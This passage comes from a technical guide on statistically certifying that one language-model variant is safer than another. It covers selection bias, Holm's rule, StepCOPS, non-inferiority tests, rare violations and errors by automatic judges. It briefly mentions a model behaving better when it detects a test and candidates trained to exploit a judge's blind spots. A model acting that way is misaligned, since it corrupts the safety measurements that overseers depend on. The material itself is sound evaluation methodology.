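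Fresh runs of the chosen variant correct its estimated rate, but they don't show whether another variant was safer. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the bias in the chosen option's estimate from that option's regret, which is how much worse it is than the best option available. If the developer picked C, fresh runs of C will put its rate near 3% but won't show that B was safer.

### Testing every candidate at once

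The developer can instead test all four candidates against A on the same runs, each at the 1.25% level used earlier to keep the chance of any false certificate to 5%. After seeing all the results, they can release whichever certified candidate they prefer.

Sture Holm published an improvement in 1979 that costs nothing. Each candidate has a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as favourable if the candidate were no safer than A. For K candidates and an error level α, the tester:

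1. sorts the p-values from smallest to largest;
2. compares the smallest with α/K, the next with α/(K − 1), the next with α/(K − 2), and so on;
3. stops at the first one above its limit, and certifies only the candidates before it.

Suppose the p-values are 0.02% for B, 1.5% for C, 30% for D and 99% for E. With a limit of 1.25% for every test, only B passes. Under Holm's rule, B passes at the same limit, C also passes because its limit is now 1.67%, and D fails because its p-value is above its limit of 2.5%.

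To see why this is safe, suppose that m of the K claims are false. The tester can accept at most K − m true claims before accepting the first false one, so the limit is then at most α/m. The chance that any of the m false claims has a p-value that low is at most m × α/m, which is α. This holds even when the tests are dependent, as they are here because every comparison uses the same runs of A.

With 2,000 runs of each variant, Holm's rule raises the chance of certifying C from 30% to about 34%. B's chance stays at 93%, because the rule still compares the smallest p-value with the strictest limit.

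Whether Dunnett's split beats fresh runs depends on the candidates. In the running case, testing all four under Dunnett's split certifies B 97% of the time, compared with 92% for the plan with 3,000 fresh runs each. If another candidate with a 4% rate replaced B, C would be the best, and Dunnett's split would certify it only 35% of the time. The fresh-run plan would pick C 81% of the time and certify it in about 55% of all tests. It does better here because it uses 6,000 runs for a single comparison at the full 5% level.

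Some methods correct the winner's score when no further runs are possible, and *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) compares several. In *data thinning*, the tester adds artificial noise to every score, as large as the real noise, and picks the winner from the noisy scores. The tester then subtracts the same noise from the winner's original score and uses the result as the estimate. If the scores follow a bell curve, the estimate is independent of the noisy scores, so the choice doesn't bias it. The interval is √2 times as wide as the ordinary one, the same as if the tester had chosen on half the runs and confirmed on the other half. In *data carving*, the tester picks the winner the same way but then calculates how its original score should vary given that it won, which recovers some of the information that thinning discards.

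Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) also randomize the choice in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*. They report that their method selects almost as well as taking the top scores and gives shorter intervals than existing methods. They suggest it for the top-ranked models on leaderboards, where an outside analyst usually can't order new runs. Fresh runs are better for a developer who can order them, because they are easier to explain and don't depend on a model of how the choice was made.

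### StepCOPS

*StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) uses sample splitting with Holm's rule to choose among language-model configurations. The 24 configurations, fixed in advance, combine six open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters with two system prompts and two sampling settings. The test prompts come from 11 public benchmarks in five equally weighted areas: safety, toxicity, truthfulness, factuality and knowing when to refuse.

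Three judge models score each response from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The response's final score is the median of the three minus a fifth of the gap between the highest and lowest, so disagreement among the judges lowers the score.

The method certifies a *floor* for each configuration, a score that at least 90% of its responses should reach. It has four steps:

1. On 4,000 prompts, find the score that 7.5% of each configuration's responses fall below. This is the proposed floor.
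2. On 2,500 new prompts, count how many responses fall below that floor. An exact binomial test gives the chance of a count that low if the true share were 10%.
3. Apply Holm's rule to the 24 p-values, with a total error level of 5%.
4. Choose the configuration with the highest certified floor, or none if no certified floor reaches a minimum set in advance.

The proposed floor is 7.5% instead of 10% to allow for chance variation. Setting it at 9% gave slightly higher floors, but the method then selected no variant in 12.6% of trials.

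In one of their examples, Holm's rule changed the outcome. A configuration based on Llama 3.1 8B had a proposed floor of 62.4, the highest of any that passed. In the second step, 209 of its 2,500 responses fell below that floor. If the true share were 10%, the average would be 250, so the p-value is 0.29%. Dividing the 5% equally among 24 tests would have set the limit at 0.21%, and the configuration would have failed. It was tenth in Holm's order, where the limit is 5%/15, or 0.33%, and it passed.

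Shihab and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 500 times and checked the results against a reference set of 30,000 prompts. The chosen configuration's floor was valid in 96.4% of trials, slightly above the guaranteed 95%. The method selected no configuration in 2.4% of trials. It certified an average of 10.8 configurations per trial, compared with 7.4 when each test got an equal share of the error level.

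StepCOPS certifies the score that 90% of a configuration's responses reach, because a good average can hide bad failures. The configuration with the highest mean, 82.4, ranked only 18th on this measure, with a score of 49.6. The configuration that StepCOPS usually chose had a mean of 78.6 but scored 65.1 on this measure. A developer who cares about bad responses would reasonably accept a mean about four points lower for that improvement.

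This target doesn't suit yes-or-no scores. All five variants in the running case are safe in more than 90% of runs, so the boundary of the worst tenth is "safe" for all of them, including E. The developer would instead have to set a limit on the violation rate and use the exact binomial test to check whether the variant is below it. With 2,500 fresh runs, B would be certified as having a violation rate below 3% if it had at most 60 violations, which happens about 93% of the time.

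StepCOPS also requires a lot of runs, because all 24 configurations go through the second step. That step takes 60,000 runs, while confirming only the front-runner would take 2,500.

The guarantee covers the jury's score on this mixture of benchmarks, and Shihab and colleagues say that it isn't a guarantee of human safety. The jury passed 5.3% of the responses that it should have failed according to the benchmarks' own labels. More runs don't reduce this kind of error.

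### A variant that refuses everything

A variant that refuses every request would have no violations and win any of the tests described so far, but it would be useless. A certificate for a replacement should therefore also state that usefulness has not fallen by more than a chosen margin.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt meant to make clinical models safer reduced their diagnostic accuracy, by an amount that depended on the model. *Enmo Safety* (2026) checks both unsafe behaviour and refusals of harmless requests before it accepts a change to a model's instructions. In seven rounds with Claude Haiku 4.5, it produced eight candidate versions and accepted two. The first reduced refusals of harmless requests from 33.3% to 26.7% and left unsafe behaviour at 1.1%. The second reduced unsafe behaviour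 to zero and left refusals unchanged. The check rejected changes that would have raised unsafe behaviour to 2.2% and 3.3%. These rates differ in steps of 1.1 points, so the check probably scored about 90 responses, and a single response could decide the outcome. That sample is large enough for a rough filter during development but too small to certify that one version is safer than another.

The standard tool is a *non-inferiority test*. The tester puts an interval around the loss and passes the candidate only if the whole interval lies below the margin. *SafeStart* (2026) applies this method to safety. It tests whether models that activate only some of their internal sub-networks for each piece of text stay safe when a server activates fewer sub-networks to save computing. Its main test, fixed in advance, requires the upper end of a 90% interval for the rise in unsafe responses to be below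 three points, which amounts to a one-sided 5% test.

Suppose A gives useful answers to 90% of ordinary requests, B is equally useful, and the margin is three points. For 80% power, the sample-size formula gives 6.18 × 0.18 / 0.03², or about 1,240 runs of each variant. If B is really one point less useful, it is two points from the margin, and the number rises to about 2,900. This test needs ordinary requests, so the runs on harmful prompts can't be reused for it.

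Both tests can use the full 5% level. The certificate claims that B is safer *and* nearly as useful, so it is false if either part is false. B must pass both tests to be certified, and it passes the test for a false part at most 5% of the time. Holm's correction was necessary for the four candidates because each added a chance of a false certificate, whereas requiring B to pass a second test can only reduce that chance.

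Requiring a variant to pass both a safety test and a usefulness test lowers power. If the two tests are independent and each has 80% power, the chance of passing both is only 64%. If the developer uses 1,240 of each variant's 3,000 fresh runs to test usefulness and the other 1,760 to test safety, the chance of certifying B, once picked, falls from 99.8% to 77%. For an equally useful C, it falls from 68% to 39%.

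Margins can also add up. If each new model may be three points less useful than the one before, five replacements could lose 15 points without any of them failing a test. *TAME* (2026) observed this kind of drift in a system that repeatedly edited its own prompt. Without a fixed reference, at least one task category fell more than 0.2 below its starting score in 13 of 30 runs. Under two rules with a fixed reference, this happened in none of 30. The developer should compare each new model's usefulness with that of a fixed early version as well as the current model.

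The chance of issuing at least one false certificate also grows with each replacement. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) gives each successive update its own error level. A developer could allow 2.5% for the first replacement, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous level for each one after that, which keeps the total below 5% however many replacements follow.

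### Choosing under a limit

The developer could also consider usefulness when choosing a variant, for example by looking for the most useful one with a violation rate below a set limit. Researchers call this *constrained best-arm identification*.

In *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, Cai and Kandasamy (2025) study the case where performance and safety need separate tests, as they do for a drug's potency and toxicity. Checking safety first wastes runs on clearly poor performers that are close to the safety limit, while finding the best performer first wastes runs comparing variants that are clearly unsafe. Their algorithm keeps running both tests on the current leader and its strongest challenger, and drops a variant as soon as either test rules it out.

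The runs needed to rule out a variant again grow with 1/gap², but the gap is now either its distance above the safety limit or its shortfall in performance. If the limit is 5%, E exceeds it by one point. If E is also 20 points less useful than the best safe variant, the usefulness test can drop it with about 400 times fewer runs, before any allowance for differences in noise. The winner costs the most, because the tester must show that it meets every limit and also beats the other safe variants. Let H be the sum of these costs over all the variants. Cai and Kandasamy prove that any method with an error level of α needs at least

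$$2H\ln\left(\frac{1}{2.4\,\alpha}\right)$$

runs on average, for bell-curve measurements with a variance of 1, and their algorithm approaches this order of growth as α shrinks. It can also report that no variant meets the limits, which a safety test must be able to do.

In some problems the limit also applies during the test. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) considers a drug trial that must find the best drug without giving anyone an unsafe dose. A developer who compares variants on live users faces the same restriction, unlike one who tests in a closed environment.

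A developer who can't settle on a limit may prefer to see the trade-offs first. Xue, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits*, look for the *Pareto set*, the configurations that no other configuration beats on every objective at once. Their method for a fixed budget allows for the different cost of each configuration's runs and drops configurations as their status becomes clear. For a budget of $\mathcal{B}$, the chance of getting the set wrong shrinks like

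$$e^{-\mathcal{B}/H_c}, \qquad H_c = \max_m \frac{C_m}{\gamma_m^2}$$

up to constants. Here $\gamma_m$ is the m-th smallest of the gaps that decide whether a configuration belongs in the set, and $C_m$ is the cost of running each of the m most expensive configurations once. A few close calls between expensive configurations can therefore use up most of the budget.

The developer still needs a limit when using the Pareto set, because any variant that refuses everything belongs to the set, since no other variant can have fewer than zero violations. The set helps the developer decide what margin to ask for, but the developer still has to confirm the final choice on fresh runs.

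### What a certificate should state

A reader should be able to see exactly what the developer claims and repeat the test. The table shows a completed certificate for B, based on 1,760 safety runs and 1,240 usefulness runs of each variant. The results are typical for the assumed rates.

| Item | Entry for B |
|---|---|
| Claim | B violates less often than A, and its usefulness is less than 3 points lower |
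| Variants | Weights, system prompt, sampling settings and filters of A and B, with version numbers |
| Selection | B was the best of four candidates in 4,000 earlier runs, none of them used here |
| Prompts | 1,760 harmful and 1,240 ordinary requests, all new; where they came from and how the developer drew them |
| Judge | Name and version of the judge, its instructions, and its measured error rates |
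| Runs | One answer from each variant to each prompt |
| Stopping rule | Fixed number of runs, with one analysis at the end |
| Estimates | Violations: 70 for A (4.0%) and 35 for B (2.0%). Useful answers: 90.0% for A and 89.5% for B |
| Intervals | Violation rate lower by at least 1.0 point; usefulness lower by at most 2.5 points (one-sided 95% bounds, without pairing) |
| Error level | 5% for the whole certificate |
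| If B fails | A stays in service |

The certificate should include the number of candidates, even though fresh runs remove the winner's curse. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether the developer confirmed one candidate or kept trying others until one passed.

The developer should write the last entry before the confirmation starts. If B fails and the developer then tests C at the same 5% level, the chance of a false certificate can rise to nearly 10%. If the plan allows a second attempt, it should split the error level between the two tests, for example 2.5% each, and set aside fresh runs for C. The developer should note in the plan that a failed test doesn't show the candidate to be as unsafe as A. With 3,000 runs each of A and C, C would fail about a third of the time even if it were one percentage point safer than A.

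## When violations are rare

At violation rates of 2% to 6%, a few thousand runs produce plenty of violations to count. More serious harms may occur once in a thousand runs or once in a million, and an ordinary test may find none. A test that finds no violations still puts an upper bound on a variant's violation rate, but comparing two variants that both rarely fail can take far more than 10,000 runs.

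### The rule of three

If runs are independent and the violation rate is p, the chance of no violations in n runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%. Solving for p gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells drug companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in their trials. For a 99% bound, the 3 becomes 4.6.

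After 520 clean runs, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.57%, or one violation in 174 runs. Using all 10,000 runs on one variant and finding no violations would lower the bound only to about 1 in 3,300. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs, or about 4,740 runs if one violation occurs.

A variant needs to be much safer than the limit to pass such a test reliably. If its true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a violation. For an 80% chance, its rate must be about 1 in 13,400. Early clean runs are weak evidence, which is why the stopping tool that Pilditch describes waits longer before stopping when violation rates are very low.

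Repeated prompts weaken the bound. If the 520 runs consist of 104 prompts with five answers each, and the model always treats a given prompt the same way, the developer has only 104 independent results and the bound is 2.8%.

### Seventy violations to show a halving

When both rates are low, the variance in the earlier two-variant formula is close to $p_1 + p_2$. Multiplying the number of runs by this sum gives the number of violations the developer should expect from both variants together:

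$$n(p_1 + p_2) \approx 7.85\left(\frac{p_1+p_2}{p_1-p_2}\right)^2$$

Only the ratio of the rates matters. If one variant has half the other's rate, the fraction is 3 and the comparison takes about 70 violations in total, however rare they are. It takes about 385 if the safer variant has three quarters of the other's rate, and about 18 if it has a fifth. (These figures are for a two-sided 5% level and 80% power.)

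Collecting 70 violations takes about 47,000 runs of each variant when the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, and ten times as many when they are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000. Simulations in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) also show that, in tests of whether two quantities are related, adding rare events raised the power but adding observations without more events did not.

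If the developer runs each model 5,000 times, a current model that violates once in 1,000 runs would produce about five violations. Even if the candidate never violated, the developer would have only a 38% chance of showing that it is safer.

### An exact test for small counts

For small counts, the tester can use an exact test with the same coin-toss logic as McNemar's test, but counting all violations, not only those on prompts where the variants disagree. If two equally safe variants have had the same number of runs and m violations in total, A's number of violations behaves like the number of heads in m tosses of a fair coin. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) derives this result for events that arrive at random over time. If A had 60% of the runs, the coin would land heads 60% of the time. The tester doesn't need to know the underlying violation rate.

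With 70 violations in total and equal numbers of runs, the difference is significant at the two-sided 5% level if at least 44 came from the same variant. This test has slightly less power than the bell-curve calculation predicts. With 47,000 runs per variant, its power is about 77%, and reaching 80% takes about 50,000. *Sample Sizes to Compare Two Poisson Rates* (Peña, 2012) explains that sample sizes based on the exact test guarantee the intended power, while the bell-curve formula gives smaller sample sizes that may fall slightly short of it.

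*exactci* (Fay, 2026), a guide to a statistics package, compares 2 events in 17,877 observations with 10 in 20,000. The second group's rate is more than four times the first's, but the p-value is still 4.2%. This method adds the probabilities of every split of the 12 events that is no more likely than the one observed. Another common method, doubling the smaller one-sided p-value, gives 6.1%, so the tester should choose the method before seeing the data.

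If both variants have the same number of runs and one has no violations, the other needs at least six for the difference to be significant. The same minimum applies to disagreements in McNemar's test. The tester can also estimate the size of the difference. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* gives an example in which one group has no events in 100 cases and the other has 10 in 100. By one method, the first group's risk is between 1% and 69% of the second's, but the interval depends on the method when samples are small.

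If neither variant has any violations, the test has nothing to compare and can't show which is safer. The upper bounds on their violation rates can't rank them either. A variant with 2,000 clean runs has a bound of 0.15% and one with 520 has a bound of 0.57%, but that difference comes entirely from the number of runs.

### How much a clean result should change our minds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the evidence in a clean result by comparing two hypotheses: the model's violation rate is p, or it is half that. The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its chance under the second:

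$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

Suppose a variant produces no violations in 520 prompts, and its true violation rate is either p or half of p. The likelihood ratio multiplies the odds that the higher rate is the true one. If p is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who began with even odds should now give the higher rate a 44% chance, barely changed from 50%. If p is 1%, the ratio is 0.07 and that chance falls to 7%.

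Kaur turns this into a boundary. If a tester can afford at most N independent prompts and wants a clean result to multiply the odds by τ or less, then p must be at least about

$$\frac{-\ln\tau}{N/2}$$

With 100,000 prompts, a clean result can halve the odds only if p is above about 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur concludes that testers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The limit of 100,000 prompts is Kaur's choice, and running ten times as many would lower the boundary by a factor of ten. Even a more favourable comparison, with a model that never violates, would only halve the boundary.

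| Higher violation rate | Clean runs to rule it out | Clean runs to cut its odds tenfold against half the rate | Runs of each variant to show a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 | 4,670 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 | 471,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 | 4.7 million |

Kaur's formulas are correct, but one of the main comparisons is easy to misread. At a 1% rate with 520 prompts, Kaur finds that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single violation. But both results favour the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five violations on average and a 0.5% rate about 2.6. With 520 prompts, a single violation counts against the model only when p is below about 0.27%. A clean result is still stronger evidence than that violation when p is above about 0.13%, but below that the violation is stronger.

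Kaur also calculated the power of eight test suites, with between 250 and 2,100 prompts, to detect a fall in the violation rate from 1% to 0.5%. The power ranged from 15% to 59%. Reaching 80% with a one-sided test would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. Seven of the eight suites were large enough to rule out a 1% rate if they found no violations, but none could rule out 0.1%. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, the suites would need to be about 140 to 1,200 times larger. The audit uses only the number of prompts in each suite and assumes the violation rates. One suite measures refusals of safe requests and another asks multiple-choice questions, so the audit shows what tests of these sizes can detect rather than how the suites rank.

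A test's value depends on how well it separates unsafe models from acceptable ones. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a test finds a violation in an unsafe model and $q_0$ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model. If $q_1$ is 90% and $q_0$ is 10%, a clean result is nine times as likely from an acceptable model, and this one test provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a 0.1% violation rate. If $q_0$ is instead 85%, even five clean results in a row are only 7.6 times as likely from an acceptable model. To measure $q_1$, the tester needs a reference model known to be unsafe, and Kaur notes that the estimate will be too high if the real target behaves better when it detects a test.

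All of these results assume independent trials, so if an expert tries a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last answer, Kaur would count the whole session as one trial. Reports often leave the unit unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses to each prompt. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the violation rate per response could have been between 0.24% and 1.2%.

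### Harder prompts with known weights

The tester can find more violations per run by using more of the prompts that cause them, then weighting the results to match real use. Suppose difficult requests make up 2% of real traffic and cause all the violations. An overall rate of 1 in 1,000 is then 5% on difficult requests, and 1 in 2,000 is 2.5%. Distinguishing 5% from 2.5% takes about 900 runs of each variant, instead of the 47,000 needed to distinguish the overall rates.

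If the tester assumes that difficult requests make up 2% of traffic but they actually make up 4%, the estimated overall rate is half the true rate. The method also assumes that the other 98% of requests cause no violations. The rule of three applies again when checking this by sampling, so the tester needs about 2,900 runs without a violation to show that easy prompts add less than 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate.

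For ordinary software, a tool can sometimes prove that certain inputs never cause a failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of a safety monitor that can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of expected inputs. The paper's tool proves that smaller inputs are safe and samples only the rest, where each run is about 175 times as informative as one drawn from all inputs. The tool works on deterministic programs with a known distribution of inputs, but a developer has no comparable proof that a language model handles every ordinary request safely.

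Weights can also apply to responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often a model responds harmfully to one fixed prompt. They sample responses $x_1, \dots, x_k$ from a second version of the model that misbehaves more often, and correct each one for how much likelier it was to appear there:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{second}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

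Here h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. This method, called *importance sampling*, gives an estimate that is correct on average if the second version can produce every response that the target can. On 313 harmful requests and five models, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling to give about the same estimates. It could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses, while 500 ordinary responses would contain no violation 95% of the time.

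A method can be correct on average and still give an estimate that is too low in nearly every test. For example, a model might have two kinds of violation, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000 per response, while the second version produces the first kind in half its responses and the other kind once in a million. In a test of 500 responses, the tester will almost certainly miss the other kind and report half the true rate, with no way to tell from the results that the estimate is too low. About one test in 2,000 will include the other kind, and that test's estimate will be about 10%, a thousand times too high.

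Angell and colleagues also found that repeated sampling can change which model looks safer. With few responses per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with 1,000 responses per request the order reversed. They measured the share of requests with at least one harmful response. This isn't a violation rate, because it tends to grow with more sampling, as in Broadwater's tests.

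### Estimating through intermediate events

*Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If every violation must pass through the events $L_1, L_2, \dots, L_K$ in order, and $L_K$ is the violation itself, then

$$P(\text{violation}) = P(L_1) \times P(L_2 \mid L_1) \times \cdots \times P(L_K \mid L_{K-1})$$

The tester estimates the probability of each step towards a violation separately, starting each step's runs from situations that the previous step reached, and multiplies the estimates. Measuring a probability of 1 in 1,000 with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 ordinary runs. If the violation takes three steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10 once the previous one has happened, about 2,700 runs of each step are enough, or 8,100 in total. The starting situations must be typical of those the model would reach by itself.

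Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to unfinished responses in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. At set points, they sort the responses into groups using an intermediate score. They continue more copies of those that seem headed for the rare event and fewer of the others, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. They prove that the final estimate is correct on average whatever intermediate score they use.

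Precision does depend on the score. In one test, a model with 33 million parameters continued a story, and the probability of a toxic continuation was about 1 in 80,000. The method was 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling with the best score, 0.38 times as efficient with the toxicity score alone, and 0.18 times as efficient with random grouping. Even with the best score, the estimates had a standard deviation larger than the probability itself, though each estimate used 14,336 responses.

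Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study an agent that may try a dangerous task many times. The task has k milestones in a fixed order, and testers start the agent from a prepared state before each one. If the agent passes any milestone with a small probability p and makes B attempts at single milestones, its chance of finishing the task is roughly

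- $Bp^k$ if every failure erases all progress;
- $(Bp)^k/k!$ if it keeps the milestones it has passed.

One reanalysis covers a published 2024 test in which Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Even if the agent had an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone, it would fail all 40 runs 2.5% of the time, so the results can't rule out that pass rate with 97.5% confidence. They are still enough to certify that the agent has at most a 1% chance of passing all four milestones within 169 attempts if each failure erases all progress, or within 185 by a more exact computer calculation. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, that limit holds for only 10 attempts.

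The difference grows with the number of attempts. Certifying a chance of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts takes about 1,200 clean runs if a failed attempt erases all the agent's progress, and about 16 million if the agent keeps it. The developer needs to know which is the case before deciding how many runs to make.

These certificates assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. The test can't check this assumption. If 8.8% of real attempts at the task happened under conditions where every step succeeds, and every step failed in the rest, the agent would finish 8.8% of the time in just four attempts. The assumption also fails if the agent learns from its mistakes or finds a route that skips a milestone.

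### Graded scores

A judge who scores severity on a scale gives the tester more information than one who only says safe or unsafe. In another of Liu and colleagues' tests, about 4.4 responses in 100,000 reached a toxicity score of 5, while 29 in 100,000 reached a score of 3. Comparing two variants at the lower threshold would take 6.6 times fewer runs if the ratio between their violation rates is the same at both thresholds. The ratios may differ, because a change to the system prompt might stop most mild violations without reducing severe ones.

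The tester can check part of this assumption by looking at several thresholds. In the toxicity data, the rate at a score of 4 was 12.2 in 100,000. If it kept falling by the same factor for each extra point, the rate at 5 would be 5.2 in 100,000. The observed rate was 4.4. It comes from only about 46 responses in a million, so the difference is within sampling error, but this check covers only one prompt and one very small model.

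The choice of threshold also matters for importance weighting. Liu and colleagues tested two methods that sample from a distribution aimed at the target event. When they reused responses aimed at a score of 5 to estimate the rate at a score of 3, both methods gave estimates about 60% too low. Their own method, which always samples from the original model, was within 14%.

### Judging the estimators

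Researchers comparing methods of estimating rare events need a measure of error that works for tiny probabilities. Squared error is misleading because it penalizes an estimate of zero too lightly. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a smaller squared error than an estimate ten times too high. Measures based on logarithms penalize an estimate of zero too heavily, because they give it an infinite error.

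Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a measure that stays finite at zero and lets the tester decide how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

$$\int_q^p \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{a}}\,dt$$

The small constant ε keeps the error finite. When a is 1.5, a tenfold underestimate is penalized about as much as a tenfold overestimate. When a is 2, the underestimate is penalized nearly five times as much as the overestimate.

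One paper tested four methods on three language models, with one, two and four layers, for which earlier researchers had found the true probabilities by running about four billion random inputs. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, the paper's own splitting method was the best on two of the models and about tied for best on the third. When underestimates were penalized more, an older method did better because it usually overestimates.

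Neither method is clearly better for comparing variants. If the older method overestimated every event's probability by the same factor, it would still rank the variants correctly. But it overestimates the rarest events most, which makes very safe variants look closer to the others than they are. The splitting method is less biased, but its errors vary more from one event to another, which can reverse the order of two similar variants.

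### The limit on what testing can show

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. They worked out what someone with no other information should believe after a program has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

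$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, a tester must already have observed a billion failure-free hours. By the same formula, a variant with 10,000 clean runs has only a 1% chance of answering the next million similar requests without a violation.

Littlewood and Strigini argued that better statistics can't solve this, because the evidence is too scarce. Someone can be confident of a much lower failure rate only if they start with strong beliefs based on other evidence, such as the developer's record with similar products. They thought such records could support only modest claims, and advised designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't need extremely reliable software. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, engineers were to assume that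 safety-critical software fails at least once in 10,000 demands.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by this conclusion but said they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that faster computers had made very long tests practical, and that the doubts were now about other parts of the test, including the *test oracle*, which decides whether each output is correct. In a safety test of a language model, the judge is the oracle. If the true violation rate is 1 in 100,000 and the judge wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000, the developer will see about ten false alarms for every real violation.

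## Automatic judges, predicted scores and shorter tests

The calculations so far assume that the developer runs each variant on every prompt and that the judge scores each response correctly. Few developers can pay people to read 10,000 responses, so a language model usually does the scoring. Developers can also save money by predicting some scores or using only the most informative prompts. But judges mislabel some responses, predictions can be wrong, and a shortened test that can rank very different models may provide almost no evidence about how two similar ones differ.

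### What judge errors cost

A judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the chance that it flags a response that really is a violation. Its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the chance that it flags a safe one. If a variant's violation rate is p, the judge correctly flags a share p × TPR of all responses and wrongly flags a share (1 − p) × FPR. Adding the two gives

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,p$$

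Suppose the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 2%. The observed rate is then 5.52% for A and 3.76% for B, so the gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.76. The false alarms also add noise. With these rates, the sample-size formula gives about 2,240 runs of each variant, compared with 1,140 for a perfect judge.

| TPR | FPR | Runs of each variant to tell 4% from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1,140 |
| 90% | 0% | 1,270 |
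| 100% | 2% | 1,910 |
| 90% | 2% | 2,240 |
| 90% | 5% | 3,790 |

False alarms increase the number of runs needed much more than missed violations do, because nearly all the responses are safe and even a small FPR produces many false alarms. More than half of the responses that this judge flags for B are safe. The effect is far larger for rarer harms. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 takes about 47,000 runs of each variant with a perfect judge and about 1.6 million with this one.

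The developer can avoid most of these extra runs by having a person read every flagged response. If that person makes no mistakes, the false alarms disappear and comparing A and B takes only the 1,270 runs per variant in the table's second row. The judge would flag about 120 of the 2,540 responses, so two or three hours of reading could replace nearly 2,000 runs.

### When the judge errs differently on two variants

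The 2,240 figure assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both variants. If the error rates differ, the variants can get different scores even when they are equally safe.

A and D both have a true violation rate of 4%. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of A's safe responses but only 1% of D's, perhaps because D's refusals are more clearly worded. A's observed rate is then 5.52% and D's is 4.56%. The usual one-sided test should wrongly certify D only 5% of the time. With this judge, it does so 17% of the time with 500 runs of each variant, 40% with 2,000 and 93% with 10,000. More runs make the error more likely because they give more precise estimates of the observed rates, which do differ.

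Missed violations can even reverse the ranking of two variants. If the judge catches 90% of A's violations but only half of E's, with an FPR of 2% on both, E's measured violation rate is 4.9% and A's is 5.5%, even though E is less safe.

There are good reasons to expect such differences. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge model overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider or family. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is scoring will mark the wrong answer as right. The study measured accuracy, but a judge could also overstate a variant's safety if both fail to recognize the same harms. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that each new release changes the outputs that an unchanged judge assesses. It also cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that judge errors can reverse a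 ranking when they depend on the model being scored. The danger is greatest when the developer has trained a candidate against the judge that later scores it, because the training rewards faults that the judge misses.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that comparing two models is less robust than measuring one, because the assumptions behind a correction may hold for one model and not the other. Checking those assumptions can take more human labels than comparing A and B directly. To detect that the judge's FPR is 2% on one variant and 1% on the other, the developer needs human labels for about 2,320 safe responses from each.

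### Certifying one variant with an imperfect judge

If the developer knows the judge's error rates on a variant, the formula for the observed rate can be turned round:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

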